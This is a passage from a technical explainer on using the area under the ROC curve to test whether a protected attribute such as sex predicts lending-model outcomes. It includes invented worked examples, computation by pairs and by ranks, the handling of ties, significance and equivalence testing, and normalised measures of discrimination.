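# Using AUC to Test Whether a Protected Attribute Predicts Model Outcomes

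## What the measure is and where it comes from

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a standard measure of how well a score separates people into two classes, such as borrowers who repay their loans and borrowers who do not. Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination also use it to measure how far a model's outcomes favour one group over another. They do this by replacing the two classes with groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age on which the law forbids discrimination.

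A lender's model might score loan applicants without using their sex as an input, but a regulator may still want to know whether men tend to score higher than women. One way to find out is to repeatedly draw a man and a woman at random from the applicants and compare their scores. If the man scores higher in half of the draws, neither sex is ahead by this measure. If he scores higher in 70% of them, the scores favour men, and the AUC is 0.70 when sex, rather than repayment, is the outcome being predicted.

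### Direct and indirect discrimination

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated worse than another person would be in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, as when a landlord refuses minority tenants. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage. For example, a club that accepts only a driver's licence as proof of identity excludes blind people, whether or not its owner intends to.

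The standard example of indirect discrimination is redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods. Race was not formally a criterion, but these neighbourhoods had a much larger non-white population than average, so the policy hurt non-white residents more than white ones. Under what Žliobaitė calls the twin test, two people who differ only in the protected attribute should get the same prediction. Redlining would have passed this test, because two people from the same street got the same answer whatever their race.

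A model can repeat this pattern without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender's developers delete race from the inputs but keep the postcode. If race and postcode are correlated in the data, whatever the model learns about postcodes is partly about race. Researchers call this deletion "unawareness". *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) lists its one advantage, compliance with laws against explicit use of the attribute, and its flaw, that correlated inputs reintroduce the attribute. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects unawareness because other inputs act as proxies for the missing one.

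Computing the measure requires a record of the protected attribute, even if the model does not use it. Developers without that record cannot check for indirect discrimination, and as Žliobaitė points out, a model they build may be free of it, but only by luck.

### The ROC curve, for repayment and then for sex

The table lists eight invented applicants, from highest score to lowest, to show how the curve works. The true label, which the model is meant to predict, is whether an applicant repays.

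| Score | Sex | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | man | repaid |
| 84 | man | repaid |
| 78 | woman | repaid |
| 70 | man | defaulted |
| 66 | woman | repaid |
| 59 | woman | defaulted |
| 52 | man | defaulted |
| 40 | woman | defaulted |

To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold and approves applicants who score above it. Each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of repayers who score above it, and a false positive rate, the share of defaulters who score above it. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar work in the Second World War.

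This list is short enough to draw the curve by hand. The curve starts in the bottom left corner of a square and follows the table from top to bottom, moving one step up for each repayer and one step right for each defaulter. There are four of each, so each step is a quarter of the side. For this table, the steps are three up, one right, one up and three right, and the area under the curve is 15/16, or about 0.94. The area would be 1 if the score ranked every repayer above every defaulter, because the curve would reach the top of the square before turning right. A score unrelated to repayment would produce a curve near the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

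The square has sixteen cells, one for each pair of a repayer and a defaulter. A cell lies under the curve exactly when the repayer has the higher score. This is true of every pair except the woman who repaid with a score of 66 and the man who defaulted with a 70, so fifteen of the sixteen cells lie under the curve. The area is therefore the proportion of pairs in which the repayer scores higher. This gives the usual reading of the AUC, which *Reranking individuals* (2024) states as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. We call this the accuracy AUC.

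The same formula and scores give a second number, the attribute AUC, when a different column of the table supplies the two classes. Going down the table, the path now steps up for each man and right for each woman: two up, one right, one up, two right, one up, one right. The area under it is 12/16, or 0.75, because the man has the higher score in twelve of the sixteen pairs of a man and a woman.

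In general there is a protected group, whose possible disadvantage is under test (here women), and a comparison group (here men). The outcome is whatever the model gives a person, either a score or a yes/no decision. The attribute AUC is the probability that a random member of the comparison group gets a better outcome than a random member of the protected group, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{attribute AUC} = P(Y_c > Y_p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(Y_c = Y_p)$$

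where $Y_c$ is the outcome of the person from the comparison group and $Y_p$ that of the person from the protected group. At 1, every man in the example would have a higher score than every woman. At 0 it would be the other way round. At 0.5 the man and the woman would come out ahead equally often. Žliobaitė labels the three values maximum discrimination, reverse discrimination and no discrimination.

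The survey also describes an extreme example of redlining. All the white residents of a town live in one neighbourhood and all the black residents in another, and the bank lends only in the first. A check that compares each applicant with similar applicants, most of them neighbours, finds the bank's decisions perfectly consistent. Yet every white applicant gets a loan and no black applicant does, so the attribute AUC is 1, the top of the scale.

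*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) notes that the AUC of a score does not depend on the threshold the lender picks or on how common the two classes are. The same holds when the classes are the two sexes instead of the two repayment outcomes, so the attribute AUC does not change merely because women make up a tenth of the applicants instead of half. The estimate does get less precise when one group is small.

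### Reading the number the right way round

Both AUCs in the example are well above 0.5, but only the high accuracy AUC is desirable. It means that the score distinguishes borrowers who repay from those who default, which is usually what a lender wants. The high attribute AUC means that the score also distinguishes men from women, which is not its purpose. A report that gives "AUC 0.85" without naming the two classes is useless for judging discrimination, because 0.85 would be respectable if the classes were repayers and defaulters but alarming if they were men and women.

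An accuracy AUC of 0.3 is a sign that the score is reversed, and flipping it gives 0.7. An attribute AUC of 0.3 means that the comparison group is worse off, by the same margin as the protected group would be at 0.7.

The measure assumes that higher outcomes are better. Žliobaitė points out that discrimination can arise only where some outcomes are better than others, as a loan is better than a refusal. Often the lower number is better, as when a borrower is charged 3% interest instead of 5%. If the correct AUC is 0.75, an analyst who uses raw interest rates will get 0.25 and report that women are ahead when they are behind. Reversing the sign of such outcomes before calculating the AUC prevents this error.

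The attribute AUC is easy to confuse with AUC parity, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) defines as having the same accuracy AUC in every group. The eight applicants' scores satisfy AUC parity. Within each sex, both repayers score higher than both defaulters, so the accuracy AUC is 1 for men and for women. The attribute AUC is still 0.75, because the model ranks women correctly against other women but too low against men, which AUC parity does not measure. A difference in repayment can't explain the gap between men's and women's scores here, because two of the four men and two of the four women repaid.

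### Approval rates and demographic parity

Most audits of yes/no decisions report simpler numbers, such as the approval gap or the impact ratio. Suppose the lender sets the threshold at 60, so three of the four men and two of the four women get a loan. The approval gap, also called the mean difference, is the comparison group's approval rate minus the protected group's, here 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The impact ratio is the protected group's rate divided by the comparison group's, here 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67. American courts compare this ratio with a limit of 0.8.

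Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires outcomes to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a single yes/no decision, this means equal approval rates, so the approval gap is 0 and the impact ratio is 1. Demographic parity also guarantees an attribute AUC of 0.5. However, scores can have an AUC of 0.5 without meeting demographic parity, because members of each group can outscore members of the other equally often even when the two score distributions are quite different.

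For yes/no decisions, the attribute AUC adds no information beyond the approval gap. Žliobaitė shows that it equals 0.5 plus half the gap when ties count as half. At the threshold of 60, the attribute AUC is 0.625 for the decisions and 0.75 for the scores behind them. Both figures are correct for the same model and the same people. Readers of an audit therefore need to know whether the auditor used scores or decisions, and two audits are comparable only if both used scores or both used decisions.

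### Where the measure comes from

The measure predates machine learning. In 1947 the statisticians Mann and Whitney published a test of whether one of two quantities tends to be larger than the other, based on counting the pairs in which it is larger. Joseph Gastwirth proposed the corresponding probability in 1975 as a way to compare the earnings of two groups. *Graphical Measures Summarizing the Inequality of Income of Two Groups* (Landon and Gastwirth, 2022) applied it to American incomes. The probability that a random woman had at least as much income as a random man was 0.351 in 2000 and 0.382 in 2017. With men as the comparison group, the attribute AUC fell from about 0.65 to about 0.62. For black men compared with white men, the corresponding probability barely changed, from 0.379 to 0.383.

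Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) brought the measure into what was then called discrimination-aware data mining. They trained linear regression models under constraints that limit the effect of an attribute such as sex, and used the AUC to measure the difference between two groups in numeric outcomes, including crime prediction. Earlier work had mostly dealt with yes/no decisions and relied on the approval gap, which doesn't apply to the numbers a regression produces. One can subtract one group's mean from the other's, but the result is in the units of the outcome and a few extreme values can dominate it. The AUC avoids both problems because it is a proportion of pairs.

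Žliobaitė's survey, whose journal version appeared in 2017, sorts discrimination measures into four families. Statistical tests indicate whether groups differ but do not measure the size of the difference. Absolute measures give the size of the difference, using only each person's protected attribute and outcome. Conditional measures give the part of the difference that legitimate characteristics, such as education, do not explain. Structural measures count how many individuals discrimination affects. The attribute AUC is an absolute measure, as are the approval gap and the impact ratio. Unlike most measures in that family, it applies directly to yes/no, ordered and numeric outcomes. Mutual information, a general measure of dependence, covers the same range but does not show which group is worse off.

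The AUC's main weakness is also that it is an absolute measure. Suppose that 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants would repay, and that a model approves exactly those people. The approval gap is 0.2 and the attribute AUC is 0.6, even though the model made no mistakes. Whether the 0.6 amounts to discrimination depends on facts that the formula leaves out, starting with why fewer women would repay. Žliobaitė therefore treats absolute measures as building blocks for the other families of measures and advises against using them alone. Žliobaitė also left the AUC out of the survey's experiments, because it duplicates the approval gap for yes/no decisions, and left numeric outcomes for later research. The survey therefore did not test the AUC on numeric outcomes, for which Calders and colleagues had used it.

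Later work on rankings and regression uses the same quantity, generally under a new name and sometimes with the groups swapped. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) describes a pairwise measure of the probability that a member of the protected group is preferred to someone outside it. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019), Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues made the value of 0.5 a training constraint called pairwise statistical parity. *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression* (2020) uses the Mann–Whitney U, which counts the pairs in which the member of one group scores higher than the member of the other. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives a figure between 0 and 1.

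*MANI-Rank* (Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison, 2022) calls its version Favored Pair Representation. It is the share of mixed pairs (one person from the group and one from outside it) in which the group's member ranks higher. A group at the very bottom of the ranking gets 0, one at the very top gets 1, and 1/2 counts as fair. For the women among the eight applicants, the value is 0.25, which is 1 minus the attribute AUC of 0.75. The paper shortens the name to FPR, which almost always means false positive rate in other texts on ROC curves.

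## How to compute it, by pairs and by ranks

To compute an attribute AUC, an analyst chooses the outcome to test, decides whether higher or lower values are better, defines the two groups and counts pairs. The first three choices determine what the AUC measures and whether it falls above or below 0.5.

### Choosing the outcome

Žliobaitė notes that researchers can look for discrimination in historical data, in a model's predictions or in the model itself. In practice, a lender can examine past decisions, the model's scores or the final decisions.

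The attribute AUC of past decisions, meaning the approvals and refusals staff made before the model existed, shows whether the old process favoured one group. This is worth checking before training, because a model that learns to imitate those decisions will also learn the favouritism. The AUC of the scores shows whether the model tends to score one group higher, before anyone sets a threshold. The AUC of the final decisions shows which group gets more loans after the lender applies the threshold and loan officers make exceptions. An audit of the scores will miss any bias that officers add, for example by overturning refusals more often for men than for women.

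To see whether a model has improved on the old process, the analyst should compare old decisions with new decisions, not with new scores, ideally for the same applicants.

Repayment is often in the same data set, but it is the true label rather than a model outcome. An AUC computed from sex and repayment describes how men and women repaid, not how the lender treated them.

Some outcomes, such as interest rates, exist only for applicants who were approved. If a lender refuses most women but gives good rates to the few it accepts, comparing only the rates will make women seem better off. Computing the AUC requires only that outcomes be ranked from worst to best, so the analyst can rank a refusal as worse than the highest interest rate and include every applicant.

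### Direction and groups

A credit score usually runs from worse to better, but a predicted probability of default runs the other way, so the analyst has to reverse its sign. The AUC depends only on ranks, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves it unchanged (Gneiting and Walz, 2019, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*). A lender can multiply scores by 100 or take their logarithms and get the same result. Rounding can change the AUC because it creates ties. For example, scores of 0.614 and 0.608 both become 0.61.

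Swapping the two groups turns the AUC into 1 minus its value, as *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression* notes. This is easy to do by accident. Standard AUC software takes a column of true labels, with 1 for the positive class, and a column of scores. For the attribute AUC, the group goes in the label column, and the comparison group must be coded as 1. But the discrimination literature typically codes the protected group as 1, as Žliobaitė does. An analyst who leaves that coding unchanged will get 0.31 when the correct answer is 0.69. With more than two groups, the analyst needs a separate AUC for each pair being compared.

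### Counting pairs

Suppose the comparison group has scores of 9, 7, 7 and 4, and the protected group has scores of 8, 7, 3 and 2. We pair each member of the comparison group with each member of the protected group. A pair gets 1 point if the comparison group's member has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and 0 if the comparison group's member has the lower score.

| Comparison group's score | Against 8 | Against 7 | Against 3 | Against 2 | Points |
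|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| 7 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 11 points from 16 pairs, so the attribute AUC is 11/16 = 0.6875. In symbols, with $n_c$ people in the comparison group and $n_p$ in the protected group,

$$\text{attribute AUC} = \frac{1}{n_c n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_p} s(c_i, p_j)$$

where $c_i$ and $p_j$ are the two people's outcomes and $s$ is 1, ½ or 0 according to the rule above.

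The comparison group wins 10 of these pairs, loses 4 and ties 2. Some reports give the wins minus the losses as a share of all pairs, here 6/16 = 0.375. This is Somers' D, an older measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.5. Gneiting and Walz convert D to the AUC with the formula (D + 1)/2, which again gives 0.6875.

Žliobaitė warns that counting every pair becomes slow as the groups grow. Two groups of 10,000 people each make 100 million pairs. Drawing pairs at random gives an estimate with fewer comparisons. In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, Muschelli (2019) drew a million pairs from a small data set and came within 0.0005 of the exact value. Ranks give the exact value with less work than counting every pair.

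### Adding up ranks

The rank method puts everyone in one list, from the lowest outcome to the highest, and numbers them from 1. People with the same outcome each get the average of their positions as their rank. In the example, the three 7s occupy positions 4, 5 and 6, so each gets a rank of 5.

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | prot. | prot. | comp. | comp. | comp. | prot. | prot. | comp. |
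| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The comparison group's ranks add up to 3 + 5 + 5 + 8 = 21. Subtracting 10 leaves 11, and dividing by 16 gives 0.6875, as before. The general formula is

$$\text{attribute AUC} = \frac{R_c - \tfrac{1}{2}n_c(n_c+1)}{n_c n_p}$$

where $R_c$ is the comparison group's rank sum.

The subtraction works because a person's rank is 1 plus the number of people below them, with ties counted as half. The comparison group's rank sum therefore includes the points its members win against each other as well as those they win against the protected group. If the four members were alone in the list, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, whatever their scores. Subtracting this 10 leaves only the points won against the protected group.

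Those 11 points are the Mann–Whitney U of the comparison group. *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression* computes U from ranks. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* had already shown in 1982 that the rank-sum statistic estimates the area under the ROC curve. A reader can therefore recover the attribute AUC from a report that gives only the Mann–Whitney U, the group sizes and whether the result is statistically significant. The reader also needs to know which group's U is given, because some reports print only the smaller one. In the example, the protected group's U is 5, and the two values always add up to the number of pairs.

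Žliobaitė's survey omits the division by $n_c n_p$ from the rank formula, so an analyst who copies it will get 11 in this example instead of 0.6875. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) includes the division and uses ranks adjusted for ties.

The survey also gives two ways to sum the ranks. Its formula for the AUC ranks values from the smallest up and adds the favoured group's ranks, while its description of the Mann–Whitney test ranks them from the largest down and adds the protected group's ranks. Both give a sum of 21 here and the same AUC. An analyst who takes the ranking direction from one and the group from the other will get 5/16, or 0.3125, and conclude that the protected group is ahead.

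### Why ties need half credit

The survey's formula for counting pairs gives no points for a tie. Žliobaitė adds half a point for ties only later, when relating the AUC to the approval gap. Without the half point, the comparison group in the example gets 10/16 = 0.625 and the protected group gets 4/16 = 0.25. The two numbers no longer add up to 1, so 0.5 is no longer where neither group is ahead.

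*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains the half point as breaking ties at random, and adds that people often leave it out because ties are usually rare. Leaving it out is reasonable for scores with many decimal places, but it fails badly for yes/no decisions, because everyone with the same decision is tied.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in both groups. A random member of the comparison group does better than a random member of the protected group only if the lender approves the first and refuses the second, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The strict formula, which gives ties no credit, therefore gives 0.25, as if the comparison group were much worse off. If the lender approves 95% of both groups, the strict formula gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, which looks like almost complete discrimination against the comparison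 group. Giving ties half credit produces 0.5 in both cases.

The strict formula can also make a real difference appear reversed. Suppose the yes/no predictor in Muschelli's data set were a loan decision and the two classes were the comparison and protected groups. The lender would have approved 50 of the 85 people in the comparison group (59%) and 32 of the 84 in the protected group (38%). The attribute AUC is 0.604 with half credit for ties but 0.364 without it, which would wrongly suggest that the lender favored the protected group.

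Most software gives half credit to tied pairs. Muschelli got 0.604 from four R packages, Python's scikit-learn, SAS and Stata's `roctab` command, but 0.364 from Stata's `rocreg` command in version 13. To check any other program, you can enter yes/no decisions with the same approval rate in both groups and see if it returns 0.5.

Muschelli sees merit in the strict version when the AUC measures accuracy. A medical test that gives a sick person and a healthy person the same result has failed to tell them apart, so giving it no credit is defensible. This argument doesn't apply to the attribute AUC, because when a man and a woman get the same outcome, neither is ahead, and there is no reason to count the pair against either group.

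The rank method gives ties half credit only if tied people share an average rank. *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression* defines a rank as a position in the sorted list, which is harmless when a regression rarely predicts the same number twice. When there are ties, though, the AUC depends on how the program happens to order them. In the worked example, the AUC would be 0.625 if the protected group's 7 came last among the three 7s and 0.75 if it came first. The correct value, 0.6875, is halfway between them.

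### Yes/no decisions and the approval gap

Half credit also produces the simple relation between the attribute AUC and the approval gap. Let $a$ be the comparison group's approval rate and $b$ the protected group's. For a random pair, there are three possibilities:

- The comparison group's member does better, with probability $a(1-b)$.
- The protected group's member does better, with probability $b(1-a)$.
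- They tie, because the lender approves both or refuses both, with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

Adding the probability of a win to half the probability of a tie gives

$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

The terms in $ab$ cancel, leaving 0.5 plus half the approval gap. Somers' D gives the same result faster. It is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. For yes/no decisions, this is $a(1-b) - b(1-a)$, which simplifies to the approval gap, $a - b$.

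With approval rates of 60% and 40%, the comparison group wins 36% of pairs and ties 48%, so the attribute AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. The shortcut gives 0.5 + 0.20/2 = 0.60. The derivation in Žliobaitė's survey has a misprint in the last term before the result, where the favoured group's refusal rate is multiplied by itself instead of by the protected group's, but the result is correct.

For a single yes/no decision, an audit can report the approval gap instead, since most people will understand "60% of men and 40% of women got a loan" sooner than "a random man does better than a random woman with probability 0.60, counting ties as half". The two approval rates contain more information than either the gap or the AUC. Rates of 21% and 1% give the same gap and the same AUC of 0.60, although men are then 21 times as likely as women to get a loan.

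The AUC of a decision has the same weaknesses as the gap. In simulations of 10,000 people each, Žliobaitė found that the gap could be close to zero under almost the worst possible discrimination when 90% of people were in the protected group and 90% of decisions were favourable. There are then too few refusals to create a large gap. If a lender has 1,000 applicants, 900 of them in the protected group, and all 100 refusals fall on that group, that group's approval rate is still 89%, against 100% for the comparison group. The gap is 0.11 and the attribute AUC is 0.56. Žliobaitė recommends dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall approval rate, which gives 1 in this case.

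### Scores, ranks and amounts

The attribute AUC is more useful when outcomes have more than two levels. Žliobaitė gives the example of a bank that assigns customers to a gold, silver or bronze programme. Suppose it puts 50% of the comparison group in gold, 30% in silver and 20% in bronze, and that the protected group's shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The analyst has no single approval rate to compare and would have to assign points to each programme to compare means, but the AUC uses only their order. If we pick one person at random from each group, the comparison group's member gets the better programme in 55% of pairs and the same programme in 29%. Ties count as half, so the attribute AUC is 0.55 + 0.29/2, or about 0.70.

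The same method works for a ranked shortlist of job candidates, but the analyst must reverse the sign of the ranks because first place, the best outcome, has the lowest number. It also works for amounts such as credit limits, but it uses only their order, so it does not measure how large the differences are. If every man gets a limit of £5,010 and every woman £5,000, the attribute AUC is 1, the same as if every man got £50,000. An analyst should therefore report the difference in pounds alongside the AUC.

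## How far from 0.5 is far enough to matter

An attribute AUC is almost never exactly 0.5, even when a model favours neither group. Someone who reads 0.53 in an audit needs to know whether chance could have produced it, which depends mainly on how many people the audit covers. They also need to know whether a real difference of that size would do much harm, which depends on what the lender does with the scores, and above all on how many applicants it approves.

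### How far chance can move the AUC

A model usually gives the same applicant the same score every time, so the randomness comes from who happens to apply. Next year's applicants would produce a slightly different AUC even if nothing about the model or the population changed. The standard error is the typical size of such fluctuations. If the outcomes of the two groups have the same distribution and there are no ties, it is

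$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_c+n_p+1}{12\,n_c n_p}}$$

according to Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*. With 50 people per group, this is the square root of 101/30,000, or about 0.058. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a model with no difference between the groups will usually give an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61. With 5,000 people per group, the standard error is about 0.006 and the range shrinks to between 0.489 and 0.511. An AUC of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable in the small audit, but chance is not a plausible explanation for it in the large one.

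The size of the smaller group limits how precisely the AUC can be estimated. With 50 women and 5,000 men, the standard error is 0.041, and adding more men would barely lower it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises fixed fairness thresholds because they treat small and large groups alike. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary sampling fluctuation can reverse an audit's conclusion.

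Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If three men all outscore three women, the AUC is 1. But even if sex made no difference, one sex would take the top three places in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time. Ferrara similarly calculates, for each group size and overall refusal rate, the smallest share of refusals in the group that would count as statistical evidence of a disadvantage.

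The standard error formula for untied scores does not work for yes/no decisions, because most pairs are tied. The AUC of a decision is 0.5 plus half the gap in approval rates, so its standard error is half the standard error of the gap. With 100 people per group and approval rates of 5% and 1%, the standard error is 0.012, but the formula for untied scores gives 0.041.

### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. When the groups' distributions differ, the interval needs a more general standard error. For each member of the comparison group, the analyst finds the share of the protected group that this person beats, with ties counted as half. For each member of the protected group, the analyst finds the share of the comparison group that beats them. If $s_c^2$ and $s_p^2$ are the variances of these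 two sets of shares, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_c^2}{n_c}+\frac{s_p^2}{n_p}}$$

If the two distributions are the same, the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12 and the result almost matches that of the simpler formula.

In the earlier example with four people per group, the comparison group's members beat 1, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.5 of the protected group. The protected group's members are beaten by 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1 of the comparison group. The variances of these two sets of shares are 0.047 and 0.141, so the standard error of the AUC is 0.217. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC of 0.6875 runs from 0.26 to 1.11, although an AUC can't exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back gives 0.23 to 0.94. This interval includes 0.5, so eight people are too few to establish which group is ahead or by how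 much.

Real audits need larger groups, but not enormous ones, for the method to work. In simulations of credit ratings, *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) found that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution were reasonable with about 10 people in the smaller group, though not necessarily with fewer. Nowak and colleagues compared several versions of the standard error and found that the best one kept the error rate close to the stated level when each group had at least 15 people. Intervals from groups of these sizes are reliable but still very wide.

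### Mann–Whitney or Brunner–Munzel

Many audits report a significance test instead of an interval. The test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the groups do not differ", and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a departure at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a result is significant if this probability is below 5%.

The Mann–Whitney test's null hypothesis is that the two groups' outcomes have identical distributions, while the Brunner–Munzel test's is only that the attribute AUC is 0.5, even if the distributions differ. Both tests divide the AUC's distance from 0.5 by a standard error. Mann–Whitney calculates the standard error by assuming identical distributions, so it can't be used for a confidence interval. Brunner–Munzel calculates it without that assumption.

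The choice matters when one group's scores vary more than the other's. Nowak and colleagues drew samples from two normal distributions with the same mean, one with three times the standard deviation of the other, and repeated this 100,000 times for each pair of group sizes. The true AUC was 0.5, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected its null hypothesis in 5% of the runs.

| People in the less spread-out group | People in the more spread-out group | Mann–Whitney rejects | Brunner–Munzel rejects |
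|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 30 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.6% | 5.1% |

An auditor who used Mann–Whitney in the first case would report a departure from 0.5 almost three times as often as intended. In the last case, the auditor would hardly ever report one and would probably miss some real departures.

Even in large samples, the Mann–Whitney test can reject too often when the groups have very unequal spreads. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated this case with groups of 1,000. The AUCs averaged 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.0155, but the Mann–Whitney formula gives 0.0129 for groups of this size, so the test would reject about 10% of the time instead of 5%. *Psychologists Should Use Brunner-Munzel’s Instead of Mann-Whitney’s U Test* also warns of wrong conclusions in large samples.

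Grendár argues that textbooks misstate the null hypothesis and that Mann–Whitney really tests whether the AUC is 0.5. Grendár is right about what the test can detect. Even in large samples, it reliably detects only departures from 0.5 and can miss other differences between the distributions. But the usual p-value relies on a standard error that is correct only for identical distributions, and Grendár derives a replacement. An auditor who wants to test whether the AUC is 0.5 should therefore use the Brunner–Munzel test, which is available in Python's SciPy library and several R packages. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* recommends it for outcomes with only a few levels as well, except in samples as small as 10 per group.

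### Showing that an AUC is near 0.5

Neither test can show that the groups are equal. Žliobaitė points out that a test may fail to reject its null hypothesis because the sample is too small, and that a significant difference may be too minor to matter. With 50 people per group, an AUC of 0.58 is not significant, but reporting it as evidence of fairness would be a mistake.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes equivalence testing instead, a method from drug regulation. The auditor first sets a tolerance band, the range of departures small enough to accept, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to a 5% test at each end of the band. The model passes only if the whole interval lies inside the band and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

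The table applies this rule to four invented audits, using a band from 0.48 to 0.52. The standard errors are approximations that assume equal distributions.

| People per group | Attribute AUC | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0.5? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.580 | 0.48 to 0.68 | no | insufficient information |
| 5,000 | 0.503 | 0.49 to 0.51 | no | pass |
| 100,000 | 0.505 | 0.503 to 0.507 | yes | pass |
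| 5,000 | 0.540 | 0.53 to 0.55 | yes | fail |

The third audit passes despite a significant result, because a large enough sample makes even a tiny departure from 0.5 statistically significant. Similarly, when Huang and Hooker examined the prices of 34 car insurers in Illinois, they found statistically significant signs at all 34 that a pricing variable was standing in for race, but only 16 had an effect above the 10% minimum they had set.

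A narrow band requires a lot of data. Even if the estimate is exactly 0.500, the interval fits between 0.48 and 0.52 only with at least about 1,130 people per group. A model whose true AUC is 0.5 has an 80% chance of passing only if the audit includes about 3,600 people per group. The auditor must also set the band before looking at the results, because afterward it is too easy to widen the band until the model passes.

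Huang and Hooker's rule puts the burden of proof on the firm. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, reverse this burden for cases where a false accusation would do serious harm. They certify a violation only if the lower end of a confidence interval exceeds the tolerance. For early warnings, they propose a more sensitive test that misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. In the first audit in the table, the firm could not prove compliance and a regulator could not prove a violation. When a report gives only "no violation found" as its result, compliance may not have been proven either.

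### Small departures in yes/no decisions

Even a tolerance of 0.02 around 0.5 can allow a large disadvantage. Suppose a lender approves 5% of the comparison group and 1% of the protected group. The attribute AUC is 0.52, but the impact ratio is 0.20, meaning members of the protected group are one-fifth as likely to get a loan.

The AUC is so close to 0.5 because the lender refuses both people in 94% of pairs, and each of these ties counts as half. In the 6% of pairs where only one person gets a loan, that person is from the comparison group 84% of the time. Because the lender approves 5% of the comparison group, the AUC could not exceed 0.525 even if the lender refused every member of the protected group, so an AUC of 0.52 is close to the maximum.

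AUC stays close to 0.5 when almost everyone gets a loan, too. Approval rates of 99% and 95% also give an AUC of 0.52. The impact ratio is 0.96, which looks harmless, but members of the protected group are five times as likely to be refused. Reporting both approval rates shows the disparity in either case.

Group sizes can also limit the AUC. In the previous section's example, with 90% of applicants in the protected group and a 90% approval rate, the worst possible discrimination gave an AUC of only 0.556.

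### The normalised difference

To correct for these limits, Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, divides the approval gap by the largest gap possible. The largest gap arises when applicants stand in a queue with the whole comparison group in front, and the lender approves people from the front until it runs out of loans. If $\pi$ is the overall approval rate and $\alpha$ is the comparison group's share of applicants, then

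$$\text{normalised difference} = \frac{a-b}{d_{\max}}, \qquad d_{\max} = \min\left(\frac{\pi}{\alpha},\ \frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are again the approval rates of the comparison group and the protected group. The first term in brackets applies when the loans run out before the end of the comparison group, and the second when some are left for the protected group. In the example with 90% approvals, $d_{\max}$ is 0.1/0.9, which equals the gap, so the result is 1.

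The correction can change the conclusion about a model. In the Adult data set, a standard benchmark for predicting high income, 24.7% of people have a high income, and the gap between the rates for men and women is 0.199. Žliobaitė trained a naive Bayes model on these data, with sex among its inputs. It predicted a high income for only 15.4% of people, and the gap fell to 0.135. The attribute AUC therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.57, but the normalised difference rose from 0.54 to 0.60. The gap narrowed because the model predicted a high income for fewer people, and women's share of those predictions did not improve.

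In a later survey, Žliobaitė tested the measure in a simulation with a known amount of discrimination. Each run randomly assigned scores and groups to 10,000 people, so there was no discrimination at first. The program then picked a set share of the people and swapped their group labels so that the comparison group had the highest scores among them. That share was the amount of discrimination. Finally, the program turned the scores into decisions at a chosen approval rate. Žliobaitė averaged 100 runs for each combination of settings.

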